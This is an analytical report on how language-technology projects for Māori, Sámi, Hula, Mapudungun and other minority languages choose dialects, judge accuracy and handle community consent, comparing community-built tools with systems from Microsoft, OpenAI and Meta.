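Five tribes of the Far North own the station Te Hiku Media, which dates from 1990. In May 2013 the station met elders and other native speakers at a marae, a tribal meeting place. According to the station's own history, *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), they confirmed that its mission was to spread the Māori of their own homelands. So the elders had settled which variety of Māori to spread years before anyone at the station trained a model.

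Te Hiku built the recogniser to transcribe its archive. The station had thousands of hours of recordings and wanted tribe members, 84% of whom live outside the region, to be able to use them, but typing out the elders' interviews by hand was slow. In 2018 it won government money to automate the work and asked the public to read sentences aloud. About 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings in ten days, totalling 310 hours, according to MIT Technology Review's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022). Te Hiku had promised them that it would act as guardian of the recordings and that they would still own their audio.

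The engineers began with an open-source model from the Mozilla Foundation and later moved to one from the chip company Nvidia. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000 and that the word error rate fell from 27% to 10%. *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* (Lee), on Nvidia's website, gives the better-known figure of 92% accuracy, along with 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English. A 10% error rate is roughly 90% accuracy, so the 10% and 92% figures probably come from different versions or tests.

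Before Te Hiku releases a model, two or three data and language specialists read its transcripts. If they think it isn't ready, the engineers keep working on it, even if its error rate is good. Leoni and colleagues, who all work at Te Hiku, describe a case where this review mattered. The recogniser had been losing text whenever the speaker changed in an interview. The specialists put together an hour of radio news to test for this, and the engineers made extra training clips by joining recordings of different speakers. The next model had a better error rate but no longer recognised some northern speech.

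Native speakers in the north commonly pronounce *wh* as *h* but still write *wh*. Earlier versions of the recogniser handled this. The new one transcribed *whakamua*, "forward", as *haka mua*, two real words that make no sense together.

An error rate can improve while this happens. Suppose a test has 1,000 words, including 30 northern *wh* words (these numbers are invented). The old model drops 60 words at changes of speaker and gets all the northern words right, so its error rate is 6%. The new model drops only 20 words but splits 15 of the 30 northern words in two, turning them into nonsense. Each split counts as two errors, a wrong word and an extra one, so the new model makes 50 errors and its rate is 5%.

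The specialists delayed the model's release. The model also confused *ko* and *kua*, two words that can open a sentence and mark tense. This second new fault worried the specialists less, because either word was grammatical in those sentences and they didn't expect listeners to object. The engineers suspected that the *wh* problem came from 930 hours of English recordings they had added, in which the sound *h* goes with the letter *h*. They then added about 90 hours of volunteers' recordings from around the country and more than 500 hours of synthetic data that switches between languages. That fixed the *wh* problem well enough for release, and the error rate fell again.

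An engineer who looked only at the error rate would have released the faulty model. The episode also shows that users' needs can conflict. Te Hiku wants the recogniser to work both for people who mix Māori and English, as nearly all Māori speakers can, and for native speakers from the Far North. The English recordings were meant to help the first group but seem to have made the recogniser work less well for the second.

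Te Hiku's recogniser can accept *hakarongo* and write *whakarongo*, but its synthetic voices have to pronounce the word one way. *Text-to-speech on Edge Devices for te reo Māori and ‘Ōlelo Hawaiʻi* (Keith, Leoni and colleagues, 2024) describes two Māori voices and a Hawaiian one. The team began the work for a woman who cannot speak and wants to talk to her family in Māori, and for a man who works on reviving Hawaiian and has lost his sight. They had only 5.5 hours of recordings of the male Māori speaker, 2.4 hours of the female one and 58 minutes of the Hawaiian speaker. With so little data, they first trained a model on 99 hours of Spanish, which they chose because blind Māori users had been getting by with Spanish screen readers. They then trained it on the male Māori voice, the female voice and finally the Hawaiian one.

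The male voice kept a slight regional feature of its speaker's pronunciation of *t*. A reviewer noticed that the Hawaiian voice stressed some longer words in the wrong place, which made it sound more like Māori. The speaker, Hina Puamohala Kneubuhl, had prepared the Hawaiian sentences herself, so the Māori stress probably came from the voices used earlier in the training. Keith and colleagues expect more recordings to fix the stress. They had not yet collected listeners' scores for any of the voices.

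### The Waikato-Maniapoto voice

Te Hiku's voices also left out other Māori. In his original plan, the University of Waikato's *A new reo Māori AI Voice*, Keegan credits Te Hiku with overcoming the poor pronunciation of earlier synthetic voices, but he calls its voice distinctly northern. The Waikato or Maniapoto tribes might want a voice of their own. The plan names Te Hiku as a partner, so the two were not in dispute. Still, a tool made by Māori for Māori can use a dialect that some of them don't speak.

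Keegan chose the dialect because he comes from the region. In the University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025), he describes this as looking after his own backyard first and setting an example for others. He thinks learning from another dialect is better than having no support, but that young people connect more strongly with their own. Te Mātāwai's *Maaori dialect and regional iwi variation*, a study of the wider Waikato-Tainui area, also links dialect to identity and to knowing where one comes from. Its title marks the long vowel by doubling it, as many Waikato writers do, while most other writers use a macron. A voice for the region has to read both spellings correctly, because vowel length distinguishes words such as *keke* (cake) and *kēkē* (armpit).

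Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and language teacher, agreed to be the voice, and the project paid her. Kingsley Eng, then Keegan's master's student, first recorded her reading from books. Keegan's brother Peter, a linguist, later supplied a list of sentences and words, some very rare, so the recordings would cover more of the language.

Accounts differ on how much they recorded. The plan called for about 30 hours, and Eng had 7 hours and 45 minutes after cleaning. Te Ao Māori News reported about ten hours of speech a day, or roughly 2,200 sentences, which would mean a single day produced more than the final total. The 2,200 sentences may instead be the whole collection, since they would then average a plausible 13 seconds each, and the ten hours may be time spent in the studio. The final total is small for a synthetic voice, though more than three times what Te Hiku had for its female speaker.

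The voice's word error rate is 6.78%. For a synthetic voice, this rate normally comes from comparing a person's or program's transcript of the speech with the text the voice was reading. It measures whether people can understand the voice, but not whether it sounds like a Waikato speaker. If the transcript comes from a program trained on another dialect, a strong regional accent could raise the error rate.

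A listening test provides more evidence about resemblance. Sixty-eight fluent speakers, including some of Katipa's relatives, who know her voice well, tried to tell real clips from synthetic ones and were right 65% of the time. If half of the clips were synthetic, guessing would have given 50%. We would expect a score of 65% if listeners could tell for 30% of the clips and guessed the rest. A professional Māori evaluator also rated the voice for naturalness, pronunciation and expressiveness during development.

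The voice probably sounds close to Katipa's, but it reads whatever text it gets. Some dialect differences are in the spelling, such as *tupuna* and *tipuna* for "ancestor", so someone has to write the regional form before the voice can say it. The tool can also take a spoken question, pass it through other systems, including AI, and read out the answer. Keegan complained to 1News that chatbots give a single answer where Māori accept several, for instance on whether Matariki (a star cluster) or Puanga (a star) marks the new year. In Katipa's voice, such an answer might sound as if it came from Waikato. Keegan says the next step is to gain control over what AI tools say in Māori.

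Keegan has not released the voice publicly. He told 1News that in law the speaker gives up her right to the recording of her voice, but that the better question for Māori is who should be its guardian. He thinks Katipa's family, subtribe and tribe all have a say because her way of speaking belongs to a community. She has ties to three tribes, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, and Keegan wants them, not the university, to be its guardians. In September 2025 the university expected the voice to be ready in a couple of months. It was ready by May 2026, but talks with the tribes were still going on.

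Keegan deserves some credit for the delay, since releasing the voice first would have made the talks pointless. But he chose the dialect, the speaker and the method before the tribes had agreed how to look after the result. The tribes can decide who uses this voice, but if someone from Raukawa thinks it sounds too much like Maniapoto, fixing that would require another set of recordings.

### Soutar and the Nāti dialect

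Soutar's group wants to bring back confident speakers of Nāti for ceremonies on the east coast's 75 marae. He says that urban life and centralised teaching materials have weakened the dialects, and that young speakers who never heard their own dialect as children tend to copy an exaggerated version of Māori. In *How AI is helping Māori recover their own voices*, Walker and Soutar describe training Microsoft's Azure AI tools to translate into Nāti and speak it, using about 10,000 written sentences and 500 spoken phrases. After a further five-week trial, the system would coach people on pronunciation.

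If each phrase lasts five seconds, the 500 phrases come to about 40 minutes of speech, less than Te Hiku had for its Hawaiian voice. A voice trained on so little speech is likely to take much of its pronunciation from whatever model the company started with. Someone would have to check for this by listening, and Walker and Soutar do not say who judges whether the Nāti is right. Walker works for Microsoft, and their article, which is on Microsoft's website, contains no test results.

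Soutar rejects the fear that large AI models will make cultures more alike, saying his daily experience is the opposite. While preparing a prayer for an opening ceremony, he traced an obscure phrase to an old song from Taranaki, and ChatGPT translated the song in seconds. He compares AI to a car, a tool that gets people to their destination faster.

Soutar's example is about understanding an old text, and models can be good at reading varieties that they write badly, as the Romansh tests showed. The fear of homogenisation is mostly about what models write and say. Soutar himself attributes the decline of the dialects to people learning from the same central materials, and a chatbot that speaks standard Māori to everyone could have the same effect. Still, he may be right about his own case. Someone who already knows what Nāti should sound like can use a general tool to learn more and ignore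 its accent, but the teenagers he wants to help can't do that yet.

### Sámi rules written by hand

The Tromsø group that makes GramDivvun has mostly avoided learning from text. The Norwegian government first funded its work in 2004, and the group moved from the Sámi Parliament to the university in 2011. Moshagen, Pirinen and colleagues, in *GiellaLT infrastructure*, explain how they build a spelling checker:

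1. A linguist enters the stem of each word and points it to the set of endings it can take.
2. Separate rules describe the sound changes that happen when stems and endings meet. In Kven, a minority language of northern Norway related to Finnish, *hinta* means "price" and "in the price" is *hinnassa*. One rule turns *nt* into *nn* in all words of this type.
3. A program combines the stems, endings and rules into a network that can recognise or produce every form of every word, including forms that nobody has written down before.
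4. The linguist tags any form that people use but the written standard does not accept.
5. The program makes two versions of the network. One keeps the tagged forms, so that a dictionary or translator can understand what people really write. The other removes them, and the spelling checker uses that one.

For grammar, the linguists add rules based on neighbouring words. For example, the South Sámi form *leah* has four possible readings, including "they are" and the form of "be" that follows a negative verb. A rule keeps only the latter when *leah* follows *im* ("I do not").

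The tag in step 4 encodes the norm. If the standards body accepts a new form, a linguist can remove its tag and the next update will allow it everywhere. A language model trained on text would keep producing mostly the old form until people had written enough text with the new one. The source files are public and record their changes, so a writer who dislikes a correction could find out when it was added and by whom, though few would know how.

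The tools can also preserve some differences. South Sámi, for example, has separate desktop keyboard layouts for Norway and Sweden, since people in the two countries grow up with different letters.

The linguists who build the tools also help shape the norms. Wiechetek, Hiovain-Asikainen and colleagues (2022), in *Unmasking the Myth of Effortless Big Data*, say that marking errors in texts showed them where the written language lacked a rule, and that they could then refer such gaps to Giellagálldo (Gïelegaaltije in South Sámi), the Sámi standards body. They also discussed norms and made suggestions to such bodies. This is sensible, since someone who has to write a rule for every word will find gaps that a committee misses, but it also gives the toolmakers a good deal of influence over which questions come up.

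Lule Sámi, which got its written standard in 1983, shows how much there is to decide. In 29,527 words of unpublished writing by native speakers, the team marked 2,827 errors, or nearly one word in ten. They attribute most of these to the young written tradition. Many of the writers presumably knew the language far better than they knew the standard, so building tools to correct their writing takes people who can tell a mistake from a legitimate way of speaking.

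Almost nobody born before 1975 learned to read and write their own Sámi language, according to Moshagen in *Developing Language Technology Tools for Low-Resource Languages*. He has led the work for two decades, and about half of his team are native speakers. The group estimates that a reasonable first version of the word network takes one person about six months, and good coverage takes at least a year. A basic spelling checker needs about 10,000 well-chosen words. A project needs a skilled linguist, a native speaker and a programmer. The estimates assume that the project can reuse software the group in Tromsø has already built, which now supports about 130 languages.

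Rule-based tools can give a small language a lot for relatively little work. Inari Sámi, with 450 speakers, has keyboards, a spelling checker, machine translation and a dictionary that recognises inflected words. But rules work poorly for open-ended writing, so a team that can build an excellent spelling checker in a year cannot build a chatbot the same way.

Accuracy varies by task. GramDivvun's corrections of North Sámi were right 58% of the time in the test against ChatGPT, while the group reports 81% for one kind of error in compound words. The group's translator from North Sámi to Inari Sámi gets about one word in nine wrong.

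Moshagen and Pirinen acknowledge that some users asked for translation from the majority languages into Sámi, but the group decided to build translators mainly in the other direction. People can then write in Sámi, and Norwegian readers can use the translator. Any bad output is in Norwegian, and does that language no harm. The group also translates between Sámi languages. The same reasoning explains why Lia Rumantscha's translator learned better from machine-made German than from machine-made Romansh. The group's choice protects written Sámi well, but it doesn't help a parent who needs to turn a Norwegian school letter into Sámi, and the group made it on the parent's behalf.

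### Hula, and a broader plan in Canada

Hula, or Vula'a, has about 10,000 speakers in Papua New Guinea's Central Province, where many young people use Tok Pisin, a widely spoken creole, with each other. A project for the language started in a WhatsApp group, where members discussing a long-running Bible translation wondered whether AI could speed it up. One of them, who had a technical background but was not a web developer, used AI coding assistants to build a site called Vavanagi. Olewale, Merx and Vylomova (2026) report in *Vavanagi* that 77 translators have translated 12,124 English sentences into Hula.

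The four administrators of the WhatsApp language group check each translation for clarity, cultural fit and consistency, so the people judging the language already had some standing in the community. If they see a problem, they leave a comment and someone submits a better version. They approved 91% of sentences at the first attempt, which Olewale and colleagues take as a sign that translators and reviewers agree about quality. The approval rate may also be high because the sentences were easy (half had eight words or fewer) or because the reviewers were generous.

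The translations contain loanwords from Tok Pisin, such as *ketolo*, "kettle", and *lamepa*, "lamp". The reviewers noted these as a sign of change in the village. If they stay in the data, a future machine translator will learn them as Hula, much as Mitxelena let *eliza* into standard Basque. Translators have also asked to be able to enter more than one Hula version of an English sentence, which would be an easy way to keep variation that is lost when only one answer is approved.

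People in the city who use Hula less pay into a prize fund, and village translators earn 0.10 kina for each sentence. At that rate, the whole collection would cost about 1,200 kina. The technology had cost less than $20. No translation model exists yet. The Tromsø group cites research in which 60,000 sentence pairs were enough for translation between German and Sorbian, a Slavic minority language of Germany. The Hula collection is a fifth of that size. The plan is to start with translation and then add speech recognition. Many elders find it hard to take part because the site requires written text, but a later version would let them speak while younger people transcribe.

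Olewale and colleagues propose a scale for how far a community controls a project. At level 1, outsiders consult the community. At level 5, community members start, design and run the project and govern its data. They put Vavanagi at level 5 and believe it is the first such project for a language of its size. The scale is useful because it separates questions that the word "community-based" combines, but Olewale and colleagues scored their own project, which one of them built. The scale also measures the community's power over outsiders but does not measure how members share that power.

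First Languages AI Reality, in Canada, is broader and at an earlier stage. Michael Running Wolf, a software engineer with Cheyenne roots, co-founded it at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, with the goal of developing speech recognition for Indigenous languages across North America. Language Hat's *AI and Indigenous Languages* quotes an interview in which he warns that the United States could lose much of its linguistic heritage within five to ten years, and says he hopes to reverse the trend by making languages easier to learn and practise. Because the programme covers many peoples, it will also have to settle separately for each language who decides what the recogniser should accept.

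### Disagreement inside a community

These reports contain much more about communities resisting outsiders than about members disagreeing with each other, because a project that has to persuade a ministry or recruit volunteers does better if it speaks for everyone. But you can see the disagreements by comparing the projects.

Keegan and Soutar both want dialects to survive and are equally committed to their own, but they disagree about overseas technology companies. Keegan told Te Ao Māori News that Māori language and knowledge are too important to hand over to overseas technology. Soutar is training an American company's tools and uses ChatGPT every day. A Māori standards body could not settle this disagreement by ruling on grammar.

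Generations also disagree about pronunciation. Te Hiku's specialists select native speakers' recordings when they want a sound for learners to aspire to, and seek a mix of native and second-language speakers from different tribes when they want to transcribe everyone. That is a sensible compromise for a speech recogniser, but a second-language speaker who hears only the elders' sound from every device may still conclude that their own Māori is second-rate. On the east coast, Soutar needs to persuade the same young people whose exaggerated pronunciation he wants to correct.

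Language communities also face the question of who belongs to the group that decides. Most members of the Far North tribes live elsewhere, and many may speak with the accent of the city they grew up in. In the Hula project, city members serve as donors, while village translators do most of the language work. This division seems fair, but nobody has published what happens when a donor dislikes a translation.

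Small teams settle questions about language informally, and perhaps they should. Te Hiku could not hold a vote on how to handle *ko* and *kua*, but it could publish its decisions on such questions, as a community panel might.

### What builders can report about their own work

Builders know things that an outside evaluator would miss. For example, nobody outside Te Hiku could have explained why the recogniser wrote *haka mua*. But nearly all the evidence here comes from people who made the tools, funded them or sold the equipment, which limits what it can establish.

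Te Hiku's 10% error rate was measured on a test set that its own specialists curated. The set presumably follows the project's spelling conventions, one of which is to write numbers as numerals. A competitor's recogniser that wrote the same numbers as words would be marked wrong even if it had recognised them correctly. This matters for claims such as Time magazine's, quoted by the NZ Herald in 2024, that Te Hiku's recogniser outperforms similar attempts by international companies. That claim may well be true, since Te Hiku has better data, but a fair comparison would need recordings from several regions, an agreed way to treat spelling differences and a separate score for each dialect.

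Builders' accounts of what the community wants need similar care. Leoni and colleagues say that the five tribes guide Te Hiku's work, and the tribes' ownership makes that credible. In the *wh* episode, though, employees made the decision. They probably judged the community's reaction correctly, but their account covers only what happened inside the office, so it doesn't show how often elders outside it agree with them. Moshagen goes further and argues that having a native speaker on the team almost guarantees community engagement, but one speaker can be relied on only for their own view.

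There is some evidence that people use the tools. Over three months, users of a dictionary site looked up examples 47,000 times in the South Sámi corpus and 47,000 times in the Skolt Sámi corpus. Each language has fewer than 500 speakers, so this is about one look-up per speaker per day, although students and researchers must account for some of them. The look-ups show demand, but not whether anyone now speaks or writes more Sámi than they would have otherwise.

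Most people care about that last question, but no case report can answer it alone. Researchers could test Keegan's belief that young people connect more strongly with their own dialect by giving some learners the Waikato voice and others a general one, then checking months later how much Māori they use and how they pronounce it. Someone other than the builder would need to run the test. Reports of failed projects would also help. A group that ran out of money after recording three elders is unlikely to publish a paper, so the published cases make community-built tools look more reliable than they are.

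### Money and machines

All of these projects have had outside help. Te Hiku had raised $15 million by 2022, according to *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* by Mahelona (2022), who helps to run the station. Much of its support comes from the state. One government programme funds its language platform, Papa Reo, for seven years, and the platform is meant to let smaller Indigenous communities build their own tools (Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* calls it the only project of its kind that a university doesn't lead). The station paid half price for the powerful computer it uses to train its models, according to the Pulitzer Center's copy of the MIT Technology Review article, and it relies on Nvidia's chips.

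Keegan's project began with an email from Google offering money he had not asked for. He suspected a hoax. The gift was large and unconditional, and he used part of it to pay Katipa and Eng. He is grateful but says that Māori can't rely on a big company to save their language. A Wellington firm, Catalyst IT, has donated a year of hosting.

These kinds of dependence carry different risks. A donor whose gift has already arrived cannot easily change how a voice pronounces *whakarongo*. Hosting can end, but both Te Hiku and the Waikato team chose a type of voice model that works offline. Te Hiku's takes up about 20 megabytes and runs on a communication device for people who cannot speak, so the user keeps the voice even if the station loses its funding. Soutar's group would be in a weaker position if Microsoft withdrew or repriced the service it trained. The Hula sentences are stored in Firebase,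 a Google database, but the community governs them and the administrator can export the approved ones.

The greatest difficulty for the Sámi tools has been other companies' software. When word processors moved to the cloud, the spelling checkers that Sámi speakers had used since 2007 no longer worked inside them. Companies later allowed add-ons, but Moshagen complains that an add-on can't underline a misspelled word or offer corrections in the usual menu, and has to show them in a separate panel. Pupils with tablets could not type Sámi on an attached keyboard until Apple added layouts for eight Sámi languages in late 2023, and Apple still doesn't let the group's spelling checker work with those layouts. As a result, pupils may never see a standards body's ruling on a word, even if a linguist has encoded it perfectly.

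Text is another dependency, and the most awkward one for Keegan's next plan, which is for each tribe to have its own language model, such as one for Maniapoto and another for Tūhoe. The voice needed less than eight hours of one woman's speech, but a language model needs far more text than any one tribe is likely to have. When a team at his university, Waikato, tried out models for Māori in general, it used the Bible, old newspapers, parliamentary debates and part of an English collection of instructions and answers that it had put through Google Translate. A Maniapoto chatbot built on similar material could speak in Katipa's voice, but much of its Māori would come from Bible translations, parliamentary debates and Google Translate.

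## Case reports: systems released by companies and governments

People who dislike how Te Hiku's recogniser spells a word can complain to a radio station that their own tribes own. Most speakers of minority languages have no similar body to complain to, because a company or ministry built the software they use, and they often heard about it only after its release. The builder still had to choose a variety of the language and a way to judge the result.

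| | Windows in Mapudungun (Microsoft, 2006) | Whisper's Māori (OpenAI, 2022) | Massively Multilingual Speech (Meta, 2023) | Omnilingual ASR (Meta, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the spelling or variety | An alphabet that a state agency had approved | Whatever Māori audio OpenAI collected | New Testament translations and their readers | Older collections, plus speakers whom contractors recruited |
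| Who judged the language | Linguists and speakers on the project | Unstated | Automatic tests, and raters who need not speak it | Linguists, technicians and some proficient speakers |
| Whose agreement the company had | The Chilean government's | Unstated | No community's, according to critics | That of the paid speakers, for the new recordings |

### Windows in Mapudungun

Mapudungun is the language of the Mapuche, an Indigenous people of Chile and Argentina. *Chilean Mapuches in language row with Microsoft* (Long, 2006) reports that about 400,000 Chileans spoke it when Mapuche leaders tried to take Microsoft to court. In 2003 the company had agreed with the Chilean government to produce a version of Windows in Mapudungun, and the education ministry, a regional university and CONADI, the state agency for Indigenous development, were to help. Linguists, Mapuche speakers and transcribers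 worked through 150,000 terms. The product involved no AI, but its menus, like a chatbot's sentences, needed one spelling for each word, and Mapuche writers used several alphabets.

Microsoft's Windows translation project used Azümchefe, an alphabet that CONADI's council had approved in 2003. Notife's *El líder de los mapuches no quiere que Windows sea traducido* records how little agreement there was on this choice. Aucán Huilcamán, a Mapuche leader who was running for president of Chile, preferred the rival Ragileo alphabet, which he considered closer to the original language and free of political interests. Desiderio Catriquir, a researcher at the Catholic University of Temuco, called CONADI's decision hasty and thought Azümchefe misrepresented the sounds of the language. Eliseo Cañulef, a linguist who was preparing material for the translation, defended the project and wanted to leave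 the unification of the language to later generations. His position was reasonable for a linguist, but Microsoft had to choose a spelling before it could release the software.

On 12 August 2005, traditional Mapuche authorities met on a hill in Temuco and wrote to Bill Gates. *Mapuche letter to Bill Gates (Microsoft)* (Centro de Documentación Mapuche, 2005) argues that only the Mapuche people may manage and develop their language, and that nobody may use it without their free, prior and informed consent. It also objects to the "unification of its orthography and pronunciation" through the Azümchefe alphabet. The first objection concerns control and the second concerns correct usage, so Microsoft could have met one without meeting the other. For example, if it had switched to the Ragileo alphabet without asking, Huilcamán would still have called it piracy.

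The company could fairly have replied that it had worked with Mapuche speakers and with the agency responsible for Indigenous affairs. The signatories argued that the state could not consent on behalf of the Mapuche, because it had taken their land and still denied their children a proper education in their language. Their point about the state was strong, but seven people signed the letter, and they could not show that 400,000 speakers agreed with them about an alphabet.

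Microsoft presented the finished version on 30 October 2006 (Zapata, 2006, *Microsoft y Google tras un mercado originario*). Neowin's *Chilean tribe take on Microsoft over translation* reports that Huilcamán told reporters the company and the ministry had acted "without the slightest consultation", and that Microsoft declined to discuss a pending case. OhmyNews reported that an appeals court in Temuco had agreed on 23 November to hear the complaint. According to Reuters, a judge there had sent the leaders to a court in Santiago. Neither account includes a ruling on whether anyone can own a language.

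Doyle (2009), in *Políticas tecnológicas y diversidad cultural*, argued that the agreement would give one alphabet official primacy over the others. This is plausible, since software reaches schools and offices that have never taken a position on spelling. However, Doyle gives no figures for how many people used the program, and an alphabet would gain little influence from software that nobody used.

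### Whisper and its Māori recordings

In September 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, the transcription model that the South Tyrolean project fine-tuned. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori, according to Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*. The Māori audio is 0.2% of the total, but more than four times as much as the public recorded for Te Hiku in its ten-day campaign.

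Four people at Te Hiku responded with a post on the station's language-technology site, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). In the passage Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, they ask where builders of such models got their Indigenous data, who gave them access to it, and who gave them the right to make something from it and release the result openly. OpenAI did not respond when Context asked for comment.

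The missing answers matter for norms as well as for ownership. Nobody outside the company can tell whether those hours came from northern elders, newsreaders or learners, or whether a program had wrongly labelled some other language as Māori. Te Hiku's engineers could trace the *haka mua* mistake to a likely cause because they knew what they had put into their model, while an outside user of Whisper could only guess at the cause of the same mistake.

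Te Hiku also fine-tuned Whisper on Māori and New Zealand English, which reduced the word error rate considerably, according to a summary by Best of AI. Its staff still said they would not deploy such a model, because of the ethical problems and the possible harm to Indigenous languages. This suggests that accuracy was not their only objection. The summary gives no error rates, so the result can't be compared with that of Te Hiku's own recogniser.

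Te Hiku has itself built on foreign models, first Mozilla's and then Nvidia's. Whisper seems to differ in that its training data already included Māori speech that, as far as Te Hiku knew, no Māori body had agreed to supply. Peter-Lucas Jones, the station's chief executive, told Context that Māori should decide whether Siri, Apple's voice assistant, speaks Māori, and that Te Hiku had turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data. Barry Soutar, who is training Microsoft's tools on the Nāti dialect, might give Apple a different answer, and Jones's principle does not settle which of them Apple should listen to.

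A company can do little to withdraw a model once it is public. In *Māori language governance & removal*, a request on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user called mmitchell proposed that OpenAI work with Māori on how it may use their data, and that it retrain Whisper without the language. Someone replied that the page hosted the English-only version and that the multilingual versions were elsewhere. Retraining would have changed future downloads, but copies people had already downloaded would still have transcribed Māori. Retraining would also have taken the tool away from any Māori speakers who used it.

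### A thousand languages from the New Testament

Meta needed recordings with matching text in languages that have very little of either. Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages*, used readings of the New Testament, which they downloaded from three sites, including Faith Comes By Hearing, a provider of audio Bibles. The readings came to 44,700 hours in 1,107 languages, or about 40 hours per language. The team built one speech recogniser for all of these languages and a separate synthetic voice for each.

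The recordings came as whole chapters, so a program first matched the audio to the text and cut the audio into verses of about 12 seconds. To remove bad matches, the engineers trained a recogniser on half of the verses in a language and had it transcribe the other half. They kept a verse only if the transcript was close enough to the printed text. They were therefore more likely to discard verses where the reader departed from that text, for instance by using a more natural local phrase.

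Most languages had only one recording, usually by a single reader and often by a man. This did little harm to the recogniser, which made more errors with men in 14 of the 27 languages that had enough test speakers of both sexes, and more with women in the other 13. A synthetic voice depends much more on the reader, because it copies their accent. Where a language had several recordings, Pratap and colleagues kept only one per dialect or script for the voice. They chose the recording that produced the best recogniser on an outside test. If no such test existed, they picked one at random, so in some languages nobody chose the accent.

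Making the recordings involved more local judgement than building the models did. According to *MaSS* (2019), a paper on the same audio Bibles, only native speakers took part, sometimes as many as 25 for one Bible, and producers could add background music after talking to the community. Meta's engineers removed the music with a program, then discarded the 15% of passages with the most variation in pitch, because many of those contained several actors. This was a sensible way to get one clean voice, but it may also have removed some of the liveliest reading.

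Pratap and colleagues asked raters to score how natural the synthetic voices sounded, but required them to speak the language only for English. They used speech recognisers to check the words, and 945 of the 1,107 voices met the standard of no more than five wrong letters in a hundred. However, the recognisers had been trained on the same Bible recordings as the voices. If the person reading came from an eastern valley, for example, the voice and the recogniser would both have learned eastern pronunciation, and even a perfect score would not show whether the voice sounded right to a listener from the west.

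**Which words.** A model that has heard only scripture might be expected to hear scripture everywhere. To test this, Pratap and colleagues looked for words that were at least twice as common in the Bible data as on the web:

ratio = share of words in the Bible data / share of words in web text

The researchers counted any word with a ratio of 2 or more as potentially religious. They then had the Bible-trained recogniser transcribe people reading Wikipedia articles in 51 languages, and compared its output with that of a model trained on ordinary readings. The Bible-trained recogniser's output contained slightly more of these words, about seven extra per thousand.

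The measured effect is smaller than many people would fear, and the true religious bias may be smaller still. The list of suspect words in English included *you*, *that* and *they*, and a Mongolian speaker said that most of the suspect words in that language were ordinary. In Persian, the model did produce the words for "Jesus" and "spirit" four times where the other model produced neither, and it wrote "hand" 15 times as often. But the test required a large amount of web text and a set of Wikipedia recordings, so it covered under 5% of the languages and had to leave out those where the New Testament is nearly the only book. Pratap and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not find speakers of most of the languages they studied.

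Counting religious words does not detect missing words, such as the word for "kettle" that the Hula translators needed and the New Testament does not contain. The recogniser spells words letter by letter, so it can attempt a word it has never seen, but it will use the New Testament's spelling. If the Bible translators used one spelling system and the local school uses another, Meta's tool will follow the translators' system. A synthetic voice may also have trouble reading text that a teacher gives it in the school's spelling.

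Pratap and colleagues preserved some dialect differences. For speech recognition, they treated a western and an eastern dialect of Poqomchi', a Mayan language of Guatemala, as separate languages. They could do this because both dialects happened to have a recorded Bible.

### The complaint from Canada

Pratap and colleagues consulted Christian ethicists about the ethics of using scripture, and the ethicists concluded that most Christians would not consider translations of the New Testament too sacred for machine learning. This may well be right, but it only addresses how Christians feel about the text. The people recorded reading it aloud and the communities whose languages they spoke could have quite different objections.

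They have since found advocates. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization* (2026) is a statement by the First Peoples' Cultural Council, a public body in British Columbia, and the Endangered Languages Project, with Aidan Pine of Canada's National Research Council. It accuses Meta of building synthetic voices for four Indigenous languages of Canada without consulting any Indigenous community or speaker. According to the statement, Meta took the recordings from Faith Comes By Hearing in apparent breach of the provider's terms, and the people whose voices it used neither knew about the models nor gave permission for them. (The statement ends with ten questions for technology companies.)

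Meta's paper supports part of this. It describes downloading the recordings and mentions no agreement with the readers or their communities. The few native speakers Meta consulted helped interpret the test for religious words. Whether Meta broke the provider's terms is a legal question, and the statement contains no detailed argument for its claim that Meta did. The statement's contributors include Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku and Gerald Roche, so some of its views come from the same people as the earlier criticisms, and it isn't a fully independent source of concern.

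The objection is strongest for the voices, because a voice built from one reader imitates that reader, whereas a recogniser combines what it learned from many people. In a small community, neighbours may well recognise the reader. Pine and colleagues report that communities worry about software that impersonates their members without consent, especially members who have died. Even after Ngaringi Katipa agreed to be the Waikato voice, its release had to wait for talks with three tribes. The Bible readers had agreed to record scripture, but anyone who downloads Meta's model can make the resulting voice say something else.

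### What Meta changed

In November 2025 Meta released *Omnilingual ASR*, a speech recogniser built partly on recordings the company had commissioned. Meta paid contractors to recruit native speakers through local organisations, and planned to record ten people for an hour each in 350 to 400 languages. By publication it had 3,350 hours in 348 languages, an average of nearly ten hours per language.

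The recordings also differ greatly in content from Bible readings. Speakers could choose from more than 1,500 prompts, such as whether it is better to have a few close friends or many casual acquaintances, and could skip any they disliked. One person began by imagining life as a bird and ended up explaining how the local birds build their nests. A speech recogniser trained on these recordings learns the words and word order that people use when they speak spontaneously.

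To measure how much the new material helped, Meta trained one model with it and one without. The material also includes recordings from a Mozilla programme that Meta supported. Meta compared the models by character error rate, which works like the word error rate but counts letters. In 13 languages that older collections already covered, the error rate on this kind of speech was 39.5% for the model trained without the new recordings and 11.5% for the model trained with them. Some of the improvement comes from familiarity with the recording conditions, because the test and training material belonged to the same collection. Even so, the result suggests that a model can cover a language for years and still be close to useless for transcribing conversation.

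Meta used the new recordings alongside the old ones. It gave low priority to languages that its 2023 project had already covered, so paid speakers did not record many of the languages with Bible data. The hours Meta lists for each source add up to about 177,700, although it gives the total as 120,710. The commissioned recordings are less than 3% of the transcribed speech by either figure.

Less visible choices also set norms. Meta accepted only languages with an "established" writing system, meaning one that was frequently used and that speakers could understand, preferably with a dictionary or grammar. This rule excluded improvised spellings that no reader would recognise, but also languages that are only spoken, for which a recording may be the only record. Some fluent speakers were uncomfortable writing or had no device that supported their script, so typists wrote the transcripts or someone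 digitised handwritten notes later. Inconsistent spelling was among the most frequent problems that Meta's checkers noted. If a language has no settled standard, a checker who treats inconsistent spelling as an error is deciding something the community has not yet decided.

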